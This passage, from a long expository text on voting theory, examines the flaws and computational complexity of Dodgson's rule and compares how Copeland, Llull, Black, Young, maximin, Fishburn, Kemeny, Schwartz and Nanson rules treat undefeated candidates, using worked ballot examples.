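Now the last five voters move A from second place to first. A gains votes only against B, whom A was already beating, so A still needs three swaps. But A is no longer between B and C on those five ballots, so C can pass B there with one swap per ballot and needs only two in total. C now wins because these voters ranked A higher. Two of them making the change is enough for C to win. If only one does, A and C tie on three swaps.

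The count goes wrong because it includes the swaps that move C past A on the way to B, even though C already has a majority over A. The number of these swaps depends on where A stands on the ballots, which has little to do with how close C is to beating everyone. Since 43 is odd, the weak rule fails in the same way.

### The Smith set and reversed ballots

If every candidate in a group beats everyone outside it, it seems natural to choose the winner from that group. The Smith set principle requires this for the smallest such group. Fishburn called it the most compelling extension of Condorcet's idea, and found it hard to imagine an objection to it that would not also apply to electing strict Condorcet winners.

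Brandt takes his counterexample from Hannu Nurmi. It has 29 voters: 10 with the ballot DABC, 8 with BCAD, 7 with CABD and 4 with DCAB. A beats B by 21 to 8, B beats C by 18 to 11, and C beats A by 19 to 10. A, B and C each beat D by 15 to 14, so the Smith set is {A, B, C}.

| Candidate | Defeats | Votes short of a majority | Dodgson score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–19 to C | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8–21 to A | 7 | 7 |
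| C | 11–18 to B | 4 | 4 |
| D | 14–15 to A, B and C | 1 against each | 3 |

D wins. Moving D from the bottom to the top of one ballot takes three swaps and reverses all three of D's defeats, while each of the other candidates has one heavy defeat that takes more than three swaps to reverse. The result is not absurd from D's side, because one voter's change of mind would make D the strict Condorcet winner. But 15 of the 29 voters rank the other three candidates above D, so Dodgson's rule fails even the mutual majority criterion, which applies only when more than half the voters rank the same group of candidates above all the rest.

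Dodgson's rule also violates reversal symmetry on this profile. Reversal symmetry requires that a sole winner lose if every voter reverses their ranking. After the reversal, 15 voters rank D first, so D is the strict Condorcet winner and needs no swaps. Dodgson's rule therefore elects D both before and after the reversal. The number of voters is again odd, so the weak rule also elects D both times.

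Dodgson's own procedure would have avoided this result, because the meeting could first have struck out D, whom every member of the cycle beats. Removing D leaves the other three scores unchanged, and C then has the lowest. Brandt notes that some writers apply the rule only to members of the Smith set, a reading that goes back to a remark in Dodgson's pamphlet.

### Clones

Clones are candidates who stand next to one another on every ballot, so every other candidate does equally well against each of them. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) states the usual requirement that removing some members of a group of clones should neither help nor harm anyone outside the group. Brandt uses half of this requirement, that adding clones should not turn a losing candidate into a winner, and refers to Tideman for a stricter definition.

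His example has twelve voters, 5 with the ballot ABC, 4 with BCA and 3 with CAB. A has five votes against C and needs two swaps to reach a majority of seven, B has four against A and needs three, and C has three against B and needs four. A wins because it needs the fewest swaps.

When C′ enters directly below C on every ballot, A is two votes short against both C and C′. A has to pass both of them on each of two ballots, so A now needs four swaps instead of two. B beats both C and C′ and still needs three swaps. C still needs four and C′ needs more, so B wins instead of A.

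Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, but the rule now counts A's one defeat twice because the candidate who beat A has a double. B's supporters therefore have a reason to encourage a second candidate like C to stand.

The defect is milder under the weak rule, but it remains. A tie is now enough, so A starts with a score of one and B with two. After C′ enters, both have two, and B goes from losing to sharing the win. With a slightly larger electorate, B wins alone under both rules. If the ballots are 6 ABC, 5 BCA and 4 CAB, A needs two swaps and B needs three. With the clone, A needs four and B still needs three. The two rules give the same scores here because pairwise ties are impossible with 15 ballots.

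### Finding the winner

Fishburn ranked Dodgson's rule as the least attractive of the Condorcet-consistent rules he compared, partly because the winner can be hard to compute. In the examples above, we can find the fewest swaps needed by looking at the ballots. This is harder in a large election because a candidate can pass a rival on a ballot only after passing everyone ranked between them, so one useful swap may require several others first.

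Suppose C is one vote short against each of six rivals. Some ballots rank three of the six at the top, then someone C already beats, then C. Moving C to the top of such a ballot takes four swaps and gains three useful votes. If moving C up on the other ballots takes too many swaps to help, C can beat everyone in eight swaps only if the top threes of two of these ballots together include all six rivals. That is easy to check for six rivals but much harder for six hundred, where we would have to find two hundred ballots whose top threes together include every rival.

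Computer scientists call this puzzle exact cover by three-sets. Caragiannis and colleagues report that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used it in 1989 to prove that finding Dodgson winners is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes". "Is C's score at most eight?" is in NP because a list of eight swaps can prove a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

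Deciding who won seems harder than checking one score. A list of eight swaps is enough to show that C can become the Condorcet winner in eight, but to show that C wins the election, we must also show that no rival can do so in fewer. In *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (1997) proved exactly how hard this problem is: it is complete for "parallel access to NP".

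We could find the winner with a device that answers NP questions instantly but accepts only one batch of them. With *m* candidates and *n* voters, no score can exceed (*m* − 1)*n*, since that many swaps are enough to put any candidate at the top of every ballot. We can therefore ask, for each candidate and each possible score, whether the candidate's score is at most that number. This takes *m*(*m* − 1)*n* questions, or 3,500 for an election the size of the church vote. No question depends on the answer to another, so we can submit them all together and work out the winner from the answers.

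Such a device can therefore solve the problem. Completeness means that the problem is also as hard as any the device can solve, because we can quickly translate every such problem into a question about who won a Dodgson election. Caragiannis and colleagues call the Dodgson winner problem the first truly natural real-world problem shown to have this degree of difficulty. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) notes that the weak rule's winner problem is complete for the same class.

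Neither the 1989 theorem nor the 1997 theorem depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis was that every method of solving it needs time of at least 2^(*cn*) for formulas with *n* variables, for some fixed *c* above zero. Both theorems are translations between problems, so they hold however long 3-SAT takes to solve.

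The new algorithms don't make Dodgson elections easy either. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that OpenAI's method does not extend to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The gain is theoretical even for 3-SAT. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

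One narrower result did use the hypothesis. For any fixed number of voters, a computer can find Dodgson winners in polynomial time, but the exponent in the running time may grow with the number of voters. Caragiannis and colleagues reported that no method for computing Dodgson scores could avoid this growth unless the hypothesis was false. That conclusion now needs another assumption, but the proof of W[1]-hardness behind it still stands.

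### Easy cases and shortcuts

The hardness results describe the worst cases as the numbers of candidates and voters both grow. Many real elections have only a few candidates, which makes the problem manageable. Five candidates allow only 120 different ballots, so we can describe any electorate by 120 numbers. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick wrote the Dodgson score as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns. The unknowns are how many ballots of each type the candidate should move up on by one place, by two places, and so on. For a fixed number of candidates, the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the electorate. *Map of Elections* (2024) used this program to compute Dodgson scores for its experiments.

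*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* lists further easy cases, including elections with few voters and Fishburn's limiting version of the rule. A computer can find the winners quickly under both the strict and the weak rule on single-peaked profiles.

In one special case, *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* proves that obeying the strict principle does make the winners easy to find. Suppose each voter divides the candidates into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent within each group. One candidate's margin over another in a head-to-head contest is then the number of voters who accept the first minus the number who accept the second. The candidates accepted by the most voters are therefore undefeated, and everyone else loses to them. Any rule that obeys the strict principle must elect exactly these candidates, so counting acceptances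 is enough to find the winners.

For other large elections there are shortcuts that usually work. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a greedy method due to Homan and Hemaspaandra:

1. Go through the ballots once, looking at the rival directly above the candidate on each.
2. If the candidate is not yet beating that rival, swap the two. Otherwise leave the ballot alone.
3. If the candidate beats everyone at the end, report the number of swaps as the exact score. If not, report that the answer is uncertain.

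Whenever the method marks an answer as certain, the answer is correct, because every swap it makes supplies a vote that the candidate needed, and no shorter list of swaps would be enough. But it can fail to reach an answer, as it does for C in the 43-voter example before A rises, because no voter ranks B directly above C.

If every ballot is equally likely, the chance that the method gives an uncertain answer for at least one candidate is below 2(*m*² − *m*)e^(−*n*/8*m*²). For five candidates and 2,000 voters, this is under 0.2%. For the 175 church members, the bound is above one and therefore uninformative.

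Real voters do not choose ballots at random, and McCabe-Dansted shows that guarantees of this kind can fail under other assumptions about how opinions vary. His shortcut lets a candidate move up on fractions of a ballot, requires at least the necessary whole number of votes against each rival, and rounds the total up. It disagreed with the weak Dodgson rule in one of 43 million elections simulated under several assumptions about voters, and that election had 25 candidates and five voters.

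The difficulty of computing the winner therefore seems a weak objection to using Dodgson's rule to elect a mayor or a committee chair. It matters more when there are very many options, for example when software agents vote on joint plans. The shortcuts do not fix the rule's other defects, since the Dodgson winner in Nurmi's example is still D.

### Repairing the score

A different response is to change the score slightly. In *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues consider scores that are at least the Dodgson score and at most a fixed multiple of it. Electing the candidate with the lowest such score gives a new voting rule that is always Condorcet-consistent, because a strict Condorcet winner still scores zero, however large the multiple, and everyone else scores at least one.

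They make the rule monotonic by enlarging the set of winners. A candidate wins if Dodgson's rule elects them now or would have elected them before they rose on some ballots. After A rises in the 43-voter example, A and C both win. The new scores are never more than twice the Dodgson scores, and no monotonic rule of this type can guarantee a smaller multiple.

The factor of two comes from the mechanism in Fishburn's example. Raising A can save C at most one place on each ballot where C climbs. This can at most halve C's score, which falls from four to two in the example. Computing the repaired rule exactly can take exponential time, but a fast monotonic version exists whose multiple grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Any fast method must have some such growth, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

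For homogeneity they turn to Tideman's simplified rule, which elects the strict Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it adds up the margins of each candidate's defeats and elects whoever has the smallest total. The rule is monotonic, homogeneous and quick to compute. It also obeys Fishburn's strict principle, for the same reason as the weak Dodgson rule: undefeated candidates, and nobody else, have a total of zero.

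This depends on draws adding nothing to a candidate's score. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) uses a different "simplified Dodgson" rule, which counts the votes a candidate needs to beat everyone, so each draw adds one to the score. In Election 2, W scores three and X scores two under that rule, so it elects X, as Dodgson's rule does.

Tideman's version still fails the other two tests. In Nurmi's example, D's defeats total 3, C's total 7, A's total 9 and B's total 13, so D wins. In the fifteen-voter clone example, A's defeats total 3 and B's total 5 before the clone enters. The clone doubles A's total to 6, which makes B the winner.

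Better approximations can't fix this. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues prove that if a rule of this type always elects from the Smith set, or is independent of clones, its scores must sometimes exceed the Dodgson scores by a factor that grows with the number of voters. A larger version of Nurmi's example suggests why. D could still be one vote short against each rival and need three swaps, while overturning the heavy defeats of A, B and C could take thousands. A rule that excludes D must elect someone who is very far from winning by Dodgson's measure. The Smith set failure comes from the idea of electing whoever needs the least change, whereas the failures of homogeneity and monotonicity look like side effects of counting whole swaps on particular ballots, and modest changes remove them.

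Even the approximations that work follow Dodgson's rule only loosely. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that a method which at most doubles each score could turn scores of 10, 11 and 12 into 18, 16 and 14, reversing the order of the candidates.

### Felsenthal's comparison of seventeen procedures

How much these defects count against Dodgson's rule depends partly on how other rules perform. Felsenthal compares seventeen voting procedures on fourteen paradoxes and finds Dodgson's rule vulnerable to nine, compared with seven each for the rules of Copeland, Kemeny and Black, and six for plurality voting. Nurmi's profile is an example of a tenth. Felsenthal's table marks Dodgson's rule as safe from electing a candidate whom a majority ranks last, but in Nurmi's profile D is such a candidate and wins.

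Felsenthal warns against relying on these totals, because some paradoxes are special cases of others and some are much worse than others. He singles out four faults that should rule out a procedure however rarely they occur:

- electing someone although every voter prefers a particular other candidate;
- electing a candidate whom a majority ranks last;
- failing to elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first;
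- violating monotonicity.

He rejects Dodgson's rule because of the last of these, and Nurmi's example gives him a second reason. His fourteen paradoxes do not include homogeneity or clones, so his verdict does not depend on them.

Brandt names several rules that pass all four of his tests and are quick to compute, including ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, neither of which is among Felsenthal's seventeen. Their existence weakens one possible defence of Dodgson's rule, that rare faults should count for less. In support of that defence, Felsenthal thinks most paradoxes are more tolerable if they appear only when majorities form a cycle, and Dodgson's rule never loses monotonicity or leaves the Smith set when there is a strict Condorcet winner.

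Felsenthal shortlists Copeland's rule, which gives a point for each head-to-head win and half a point for a draw, and Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' ballots. He prefers Kemeny's when there are few candidates, because it leaves fewer ties. But finding a Kemeny winner and finding a Dodgson winner are both complete for parallel access to NP, so anyone who accepts Felsenthal's recommendation can't reject Dodgson's rule merely because it is hard to compute.

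## Copeland, Black, Young and maximin: rules that turn on how a tie is counted

Copeland's rule, one of the two on Felsenthal's shortlist, gives half a point for a draw and violates even the inclusion version of the principle. It would satisfy the strict principle if a draw earned a full point. Black's rule and Young's rule also each have two versions that treat draws differently, and only one version of each satisfies the principle. Maximin, which ranks candidates only by their worst head-to-head result, satisfies it without any adjustment.

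### Copeland's rule and Llull's

One family of voting rules gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win, nothing for a defeat and β points for a draw, where β is between 0 and 1. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues introduced this family in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) because researchers were using Copeland's name for two different rules, usually the one with β = ½ but sometimes the one with β = 0. They call the version with β = 1 Llull's rule, after the medieval Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull.

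Llull wanted to help religious communities choose their prelates. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim 2001) contains the first edition of the text that explains his method most clearly. Hägele and Pukelsheim think he wrote it well before 1283. In his example the sixteen electors are also the candidates, and a chart lists all 120 pairs. Each pair in turn leaves the hall while the other fourteen vote on which of the two is worthier. The winner of each vote gets a dot on the chart, and if the vote is tied, both get one. The candidate with the most dots wins.

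Hägele and Pukelsheim suggest a theological reason for the second dot. Llull believed that each contest had one right answer, God's, so a tie meant the electors had failed to recognise it. Two dots keep the pair level with each other but give both an advantage over everyone else. In 1299 Llull proposed a shorter method, in which the winner of each vote meets the next candidate, but he gave no instructions for a tie. Hägele and Pukelsheim call this a "fatal omission", because only one candidate can go on to the next vote.

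Llull's rule obeys the strict principle because it elects whoever has the fewest defeats. With *m* candidates, everyone has *m* − 1 contests and gets a point from each one they do not lose, so an undefeated candidate scores *m* − 1 and anyone with a defeat scores less. With β = 0 the rule instead elects whoever has the most wins, and with β = ½ it elects whoever has the largest surplus of wins over defeats.

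In Election 1 (BAC, CBA), B has a win and a draw, worth 1 + β, and C has two draws, worth 2β, so any β below 1 puts B ahead of C and violates the strict principle. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) uses an election with the same Llull scores, 2, 2 and 1, to show that Llull's rule and Copeland's can choose different winners from the same ballots.

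| Election | β = 0 | β = ½ | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **B 1**, A 0, C 0 | **B 1.5**, C 1, A 0.5 | **B 2**, **C 2**, A 1 |
| 2 | **X 3**, A 2, W 1, B 1, C 0 | **X 3**, W 2.5, A 2.5, B 1.5, C 0.5 | **W 4**, X 3, A 3, B 2, C 1 |
| 3 | **A 1**, **B 1**, **C 1**, W 0 | **W**, **A**, **B**, **C**, all 1.5 | **W 3**, A 2, B 2, C 2 |

In Election 2 (WXABC, WXABC, ABCWX, XABCW), W is the only undefeated candidate, but the usual Copeland rule elects X, who lost to W by 3 to 1. If a tie earns β points, W has 1 + 3β points against X's 3, so W wins alone only if β is more than two thirds.

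Setting β at 0.9 would fix this election but not the general problem. A, B and C are clones. If A were the only clone standing, W would have 1 + β points and X would have 1, so W would win for any β above zero. This is consistent with *When ties are possible*, which proves that Copeland's rule elects only undefeated candidates when there are three candidates and somebody is undefeated. But each further clone of A gives X a full point and W only β. With *k* clones, X overtakes W once *k* is greater than 1/(1 − β), which takes three clones when β = ½ and eleven when β = 0.9. Every β below 1 therefore violates the inclusion version as well, if enough candidates stand.

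Faliszewski and colleagues compare Copeland's rule to the group stage of the football World Cup, where a win earns three points and a draw earns one, so β = ⅓. A team that draws all three matches gets three points and finishes below a team with a win, a draw and a defeat. Anyone who accepts this in football needs a reason to object to X's victory in Election 2. The stability argument might be one, because a majority of voters prefer W to X and could act on that preference, which has no equivalent in football.

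The value of a draw also affects how hard it is to predict or rig an election. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) studies whether a given party could provide the winner when each party nominates one of its members. With only two voters, this is easy to decide under Llull's rule. A candidate can be the sole winner only by beating every other nominee, so we check whether the party has a member who beats at least one member of each rival party. For every β below 1, the number of draws matters too, and the problem is NP-complete (among the hardest in NP) even if no party has more than two members.

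Llull's rule does worse on another test, in which an organiser can add any number of candidates from a given list to help a favourite win. Faliszewski and colleagues show that a computer can quickly determine whether this will work when β is 0 or 1, but that the problem is NP-hard for every value in between.

### Black's rule and the Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda presented his method to the French Academy in 1770. With *m* candidates, a ballot gives *m* − 1 points to the first-place candidate, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero for the last. A candidate's score equals their total votes across all their head-to-head contests, because a ballot that ranks them above three others gives them three points and one vote in each of three contests. The Borda scores in the test elections are therefore the row totals of the tables in the first section.

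A strict Condorcet winner can lose under Borda's method. If three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA, A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but B wins with 7 points to A's 6. In 1958 Duncan Black proposed a compromise that elects the strict Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the highest Borda score.

A single draw is enough to prevent a candidate from being a strict Condorcet winner, so Black's rule uses the Borda count in all three test elections. In Election 1, B wins with 3 points, against 2 for C and 1 for A. In Election 3, all four candidates tie with 9 points. In Election 2, A wins with 11 points, against 10 for X, 9 for W, 7 for B and 3 for C. But A loses to X by 3 to 1, so Black's rule breaks the inclusion version too.

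A is two points ahead of W even though they drew with each other. *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule* (Barberà and Bossert, 2025) splits the difference between two candidates' Borda scores into the votes each receives against the other and the number of candidates ranked between them. A and W have two votes each, so A's lead comes from the second part. B and C are between them on each of the two ballots that rank A higher, giving A four points. Only X is between them on each of the two ballots that rank W higher, giving W two.

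A's lead thus depends on B and C, although every voter ranks both of them below A. If B and C withdraw, W has 5 points, X has 4 and A has 3, so Black's rule elects W. Copying the ballots doesn't change the result under Black's rule, because it multiplies all the Borda scores by the same number and leaves every draw a draw. It doesn't change the result under Copeland's rule either. Enough copies always restore the inclusion version for Dodgson's rule, but no number of copies restores it for Black's or Copeland's.

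The weak Black rule satisfies the strict principle because it elects all the undefeated candidates whenever there are any, and uses the Borda count only when there are none. Brandt and colleagues point out that Fishburn called this rule Black's in 1977, just as he used Dodgson's name for the weak Dodgson rule.

So it is rather unimpressive that the rule satisfies the principle, since we could attach the same first step to any rule, including one that otherwise picks a winner by alphabetical order. In 1978, Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick made a similar complaint about Black's own proposal, calling it "somewhat ad hoc" because Black joined two methods without asking which properties an election needs and which rules have them. Barberà and Bossert try to answer this by deriving Black's rule from general conditions, which they believe nobody had done before. They start from the fact that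 Borda and Condorcet always agree about two candidates who are next to each other on every ballot. They then extend this to cases in which other candidates stand between the two, but only on ballots that rank the two in the same order. Their derivation covers Black's original rule but not the weak one.

A middle course is to apply the Borda count only to the undefeated candidates whenever there are any. This obeys the inclusion version and leaves fewer ties. It elects W in Elections 2 and 3 but B alone in Election 1, so it still breaks the full principle.

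### Deleting voters: Young's rule

Young's rule, from 1977, resembles Dodgson's but removes voters instead of changing their ballots. A candidate's Young score is the smallest number of voters whose removal leaves that candidate undefeated, and the candidate with the lowest score wins. As with the weak Dodgson rule, only undefeated candidates score zero, so the rule satisfies the strict principle.

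Caragiannis and colleagues work through an example with the ballots ABCD, ABCD, ABDC, CADB, DBAC and DBCA. A beats everyone and scores zero. B loses only to A, by 4 to 2, so we need to remove at least two of the voters who prefer A to B. Removing both ABCD voters doesn't work, because it turns B's 3–3 draw with D into a 3–1 loss. Removing one ABCD voter and the CADB voter works, because B then draws 2–2 with both A and D, so B's score is two. Each removal affects all of a candidate's contests at once, which is why Young scores can be hard to compute when there are many candidates.

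Under the strong Young rule, enough voters must be removed to make the candidate a strict Condorcet winner. The names can be confusing because "Young's rule" without an adjective means the lenient version, while "Dodgson's rule" means the strict one. Some researchers, including Rothe and colleagues, have studied the strong version under Young's name.

The strong Young rule gives the right answer in all three test elections. In Election 1, removing either voter leaves one ballot, with B or C at the top, so B and C tie on a score of one. In Elections 2 and 3, W needs one voter removed and every other candidate needs at least three. Removing a single voter can break several draws at once. In Election 3, removing the ABCW voter gives W a 3–2 win over every rival, whereas Dodgson's rule would count three separate swaps.

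But the strong Young rule still fails in other elections. Brandt and colleagues give the two ballots ABC and CBA, on which all three candidates tie with one another and so are all undefeated. Removing one ballot makes either A or C a strict Condorcet winner. B is second on both ballots, so no removal can make it one, and the rule elects only A and C.

The same thing happens on every single-peaked profile where the two middle voters have different favourites. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that removing one voter is then enough, because it leaves a single middle voter. That voter is always one of the original two, so the favourites of those two win with a score of one, and any undefeated candidates between them lose.

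These results satisfy the inclusion version, but a slightly larger example shows that the strong Young rule can break that too. Suppose the four ballots are DABEC, ABECD, ECBDA and CBDAE. B ties with A and C, and beats D and E by 3 to 1. A loses to D, C loses to E, and D and E lose to B, so B is the only undefeated candidate. But B is between A and C on every ballot, so each voter who prefers B to one of them prefers the other to B. No set of removals can therefore give B a majority over both, even if the ballots are copied first. Each of the other four candidates is first on one ballot and needs the removal of the other three voters, so the strong Young rule elects everyone except B.

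### Maximin and Fishburn's own rule

Maximin scores each candidate by the fewest votes they receive in any head-to-head contest and elects the candidate with the highest score. It is also named after Paul Simpson and Gerald Kramer. Felsenthal lists it as "Condorcet's procedure", following Black's reading of what Condorcet would have wanted when there is a cycle.

Condorcet's text is clear only for three candidates. As *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* explains, Condorcet proposed keeping the two largest majorities in the cycle and disregarding the smallest, and maximin, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule all give this result. So with three candidates and no draws, the three rules always agree. In Election 1, maximin elects B and C while Dodgson's rule elects only B, and this difference is due entirely to how the two rules treat draws.

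To see that maximin obeys the strict principle, let there be *n* voters:

1. A defeated candidate has fewer than *n*/2 votes in some contest. An undefeated candidate has at least *n*/2 in every contest. So if anyone is undefeated, only undefeated candidates can win.
2. If there are several undefeated candidates, they have all drawn with one another. The worst result of each is therefore exactly *n*/2, so they tie and all win.

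Maximin differs from Copeland's rule in the second step. B's victory over A in Election 1 adds nothing to B's maximin score, because it doesn't improve B's worst result.

Fishburn also proposed a rule in 1977. As Brandt and colleagues define it, a candidate wins if no other candidate is better placed. Candidate *a* is better placed than candidate *b* if every candidate who beats *a* also beats *b*, and at least one candidate beats *b* but not *a*. For example, if only C beats A, but C and D both beat B, then A is better placed than B, so B cannot win.

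Fishburn's rule obeys the strict principle because nobody can be better placed than an undefeated candidate, and an undefeated candidate is better placed than anyone who has lost a contest. Llull's rule counts how many rivals beat a candidate, while Fishburn's compares which rivals do. Every Llull winner also wins under Fishburn's rule, since any candidate better placed than a Llull winner would have fewer defeats.

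### What the obedient rules get wrong

Obeying the strict principle does not stop a rule from electing a candidate who loses every contest. Here is an example with nine voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | ABCD |
| 2 | BCAD |
| 1 | CABD |
| 1 | DABC |
| 1 | DBCA |
| 2 | DCAB |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 6 to 3. D loses to all three by 5 to 4. In their worst pairwise contests, A, B and C each get three votes and D gets four, so maximin elects D. D is outside the Smith set, and five of the nine voters rank D last. Young's rule also elects D, because removing one of those five voters leaves D tied 4 to 4 with every other candidate, whereas A, B and C each need at least three removals to be undefeated.

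A, B and C are clones. If A had been D's only opponent, A would have won by 5 to 4. Under both rules, the majority loses the election because it has three candidates and disagrees about their order. Maximin and Young's rule also elect D in Nurmi's profile, as Dodgson's rule does.

Felsenthal rejects both rules for this reason. His table also lists both as vulnerable to the no-show paradox, in which some voters get a better result by not voting.

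This is a fault of maximin and Young's rule, not of Fishburn's principle. If we apply maximin only to the members of the Smith set, the proof above still works, because every undefeated candidate belongs to that set and a member can lose only to another member. The restricted rule obeys the strict principle and cannot elect D.

Llull's rule and Fishburn's rule always choose winners from the Smith set. If the set has *s* members, each of them has at most *s* − 1 defeats, all against other members, while anyone outside has at least *s*. Llull's rule therefore ranks every member above every outsider, and Fishburn's rule does too. Under both rules, copying the ballots doesn't change the result, and a winner who rises on some ballots remains a winner.

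Their main disadvantage is that they leave more ties, because they ignore the size of each victory. In any cycle of three candidates, both rules elect all three, even if two of the majorities are overwhelming and the third is a single vote.

Adding a clone can also make a winning candidate lose under Llull's rule. In the earlier example with 5 ABC, 4 BCA and 3 CAB ballots, each candidate has one win and one defeat, so all three tie. If C′ enters directly below C on every ballot, A has two defeats while B and C still have one each, so A no longer wins. Fishburn's rule keeps A among the winners, because B and C each lose to a candidate who does not beat A.

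The weak Black rule cannot elect someone who loses every contest, because such a candidate receives less than half the votes in each one and so has a below-average Borda score. But it can still elect someone outside the Smith set. If a new candidate, E, is placed directly below D on all 29 ballots in Nurmi's profile, D still loses to A, B and C but beats E by 29 to 0. The Borda scores are then 71 for D, 61 for A, 60 for C, 56 for B and 42 for E. Every candidate loses to another, so both versions of Black's rule use these scores and elect D. Felsenthal considers Black's rule not much better than maximin or Young's because it can come this close to electing a candidate who loses every contest.

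Young's rule has two further problems. Brandt and colleagues prove that finding its winners is complete for parallel access to NP, as it is for Dodgson's rule. The other obedient rules discussed here need only the head-to-head results, which are easy to count. Copying every ballot can also change the winner under Young's rule. Rothe and colleagues report that Fishburn showed this by adapting a profile of Young's with 37 voters and five candidates.

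Fishburn's remedy was a limiting version, as with Dodgson's rule. This version still obeys the strict principle, because an undefeated candidate needs no removals, while a candidate who has lost by *d* votes needs at least *d* removals for each copy of the electorate. Young showed that linear programming can find this version's winners efficiently.

| Rule | Election 1 | Election 2 | Election 3 | Strict principle | Inclusion version |
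|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland, β = 0 | B | X | A, B, C | breaks | breaks |
| Copeland, β = ½ | B | X | W, A, B, C | breaks | breaks |
| Llull (β = 1) | B, C | W | W | obeys | obeys |
| Black | B | A | W, A, B, C | breaks | breaks |
| Weak Black | B, C | W | W | obeys | obeys |
| Strong Young | B, C | W | W | breaks | breaks |
| Young | B, C | W | W | obeys | obeys |
| Maximin | B, C | W | W | obeys | obeys |
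| Fishburn | B, C | W | W | obeys | obeys |

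## Kemeny, Schwartz and Nanson: rules that obey only when majorities do not cycle

Kemeny's rule, which Felsenthal prefers when there are few candidates, violates the strict principle in a different way from Copeland's or Dodgson's. It elects every undefeated candidate but can also elect defeated ones. The same is true of the Schwartz set and of two of the three rules called Nanson's rule. The extra winners usually come from a majority cycle, and all four rules satisfy the principle when the voters' opinions lie along a line.

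### Rankings and chains of defeats

John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, scores every possible ranking of the candidates by how much it disagrees with the voters. For each pair of candidates, we count the voters who prefer the lower-placed one, then add up these counts. A candidate wins by coming first in a ranking with the lowest total. Theorists value the rule partly because it is the only Condorcet-consistent one that treats all candidates alike and, when two separate groups of voters are combined, keeps any ranking it chose for both.

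In Election 3 (WABC, WBCA, WCAB, ABCW, BCAW, CABW), W draws 3–3 with everyone, so a ranking has 9 disagreements with voters over W's three contests wherever it places W. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB each add 8 disagreements, and the other three orders of A, B and C each add 10. The lowest total is therefore 17, and twelve rankings achieve it, since W can take any of four places in each of the three best orders. Each candidate comes first in three of the twelve, so all four win. If the committee then draws lots, W, the only undefeated candidate, has a one in four chance of taking office.

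Under Kemeny's rule, every undefeated candidate is among the winners. Suppose a ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters has D first and an undefeated candidate U lower down, and we move U to the top. For each candidate that U passes, we stop counting the voters who prefer U and start counting those who prefer the other candidate. The second group is never larger, because U is undefeated, so the new ranking also has the fewest disagreements and U wins. If U had beaten D, the move would have reduced the disagreements, which is impossible. A defeated candidate can therefore win only if it draws with every undefeated candidate.

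Thomas Schwartz's 1972 rule is based on chains of defeats. There is a chain from *x* to *y* if *x* beats *y*, or beats someone who beats *y*, and so on. A candidate belongs to the Schwartz set, and wins, if they have a chain back to everyone who has a chain to them. In Election 3, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each of the three has a chain to the other two. Nobody beats W, so nobody has a chain to W, and all four candidates win again.

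An undefeated candidate always belongs to the Schwartz set, for the same reason that W does. If an undefeated candidate has beaten D, no chain of wins leads from D back to that candidate, so D cannot win. Here too, then, a defeated winner must have drawn with every undefeated candidate. These failures are therefore milder than the failure of Dodgson's or Copeland's rule in Election 2, where X wins alone after losing to W. Kemeny's rule and the Schwartz set both elect W alone there. Copying the ballots removes the extra winners under Dodgson's rule, but it does not remove those in Election 3 here, because it leaves the draws and the cycle unchanged.

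### Nanson's eliminations

In *Cases of More than Three Candidates*, part of his 1882 study of election methods, the Melbourne mathematician Edward Nanson proposed a series of Borda counts, with some candidates dropping out after each. Three versions are in use:

- The original version removes everyone whose score is average or lower.
- The below-average version, due to Schwartz, removes everyone whose score is lower than average.
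- The lowest-score version, due to Fishburn, removes whoever has the lowest score.

Each version recounts the ballots among the remaining candidates and repeats the process. Brandt and colleagues define the original version so that it stops when all the remaining candidates have the same score, and they all win. The milder versions stop under the same condition. In Election 3 all four candidates start with 9 points, so every version elects all of them.

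Suppose there are *n* voters and *k* candidates still in the count. Each ballot is worth *k*(*k* − 1)/2 points in total, so the average score is *n*(*k* − 1)/2. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of their votes in the *k* − 1 head-to-head contests. A strict Condorcet winner gets more than *n*/2 votes in each contest, so their score is above average and they survive every count. Nanson used this argument to show that his method always elects such a candidate.

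A candidate who draws every contest gets *n*/2 votes in each, and so has exactly the average score. The original version removes this candidate unless everyone else also has the average score. For example, counting the six ballots of Election 3 twice and adding the ballots WABC and ABCW gives an election in which W draws 7–7 with each rival. A beats B by 10 to 4, B beats C by 10 to 4, and C beats A by 8 to 6.

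| | A | B | C | W | Average |
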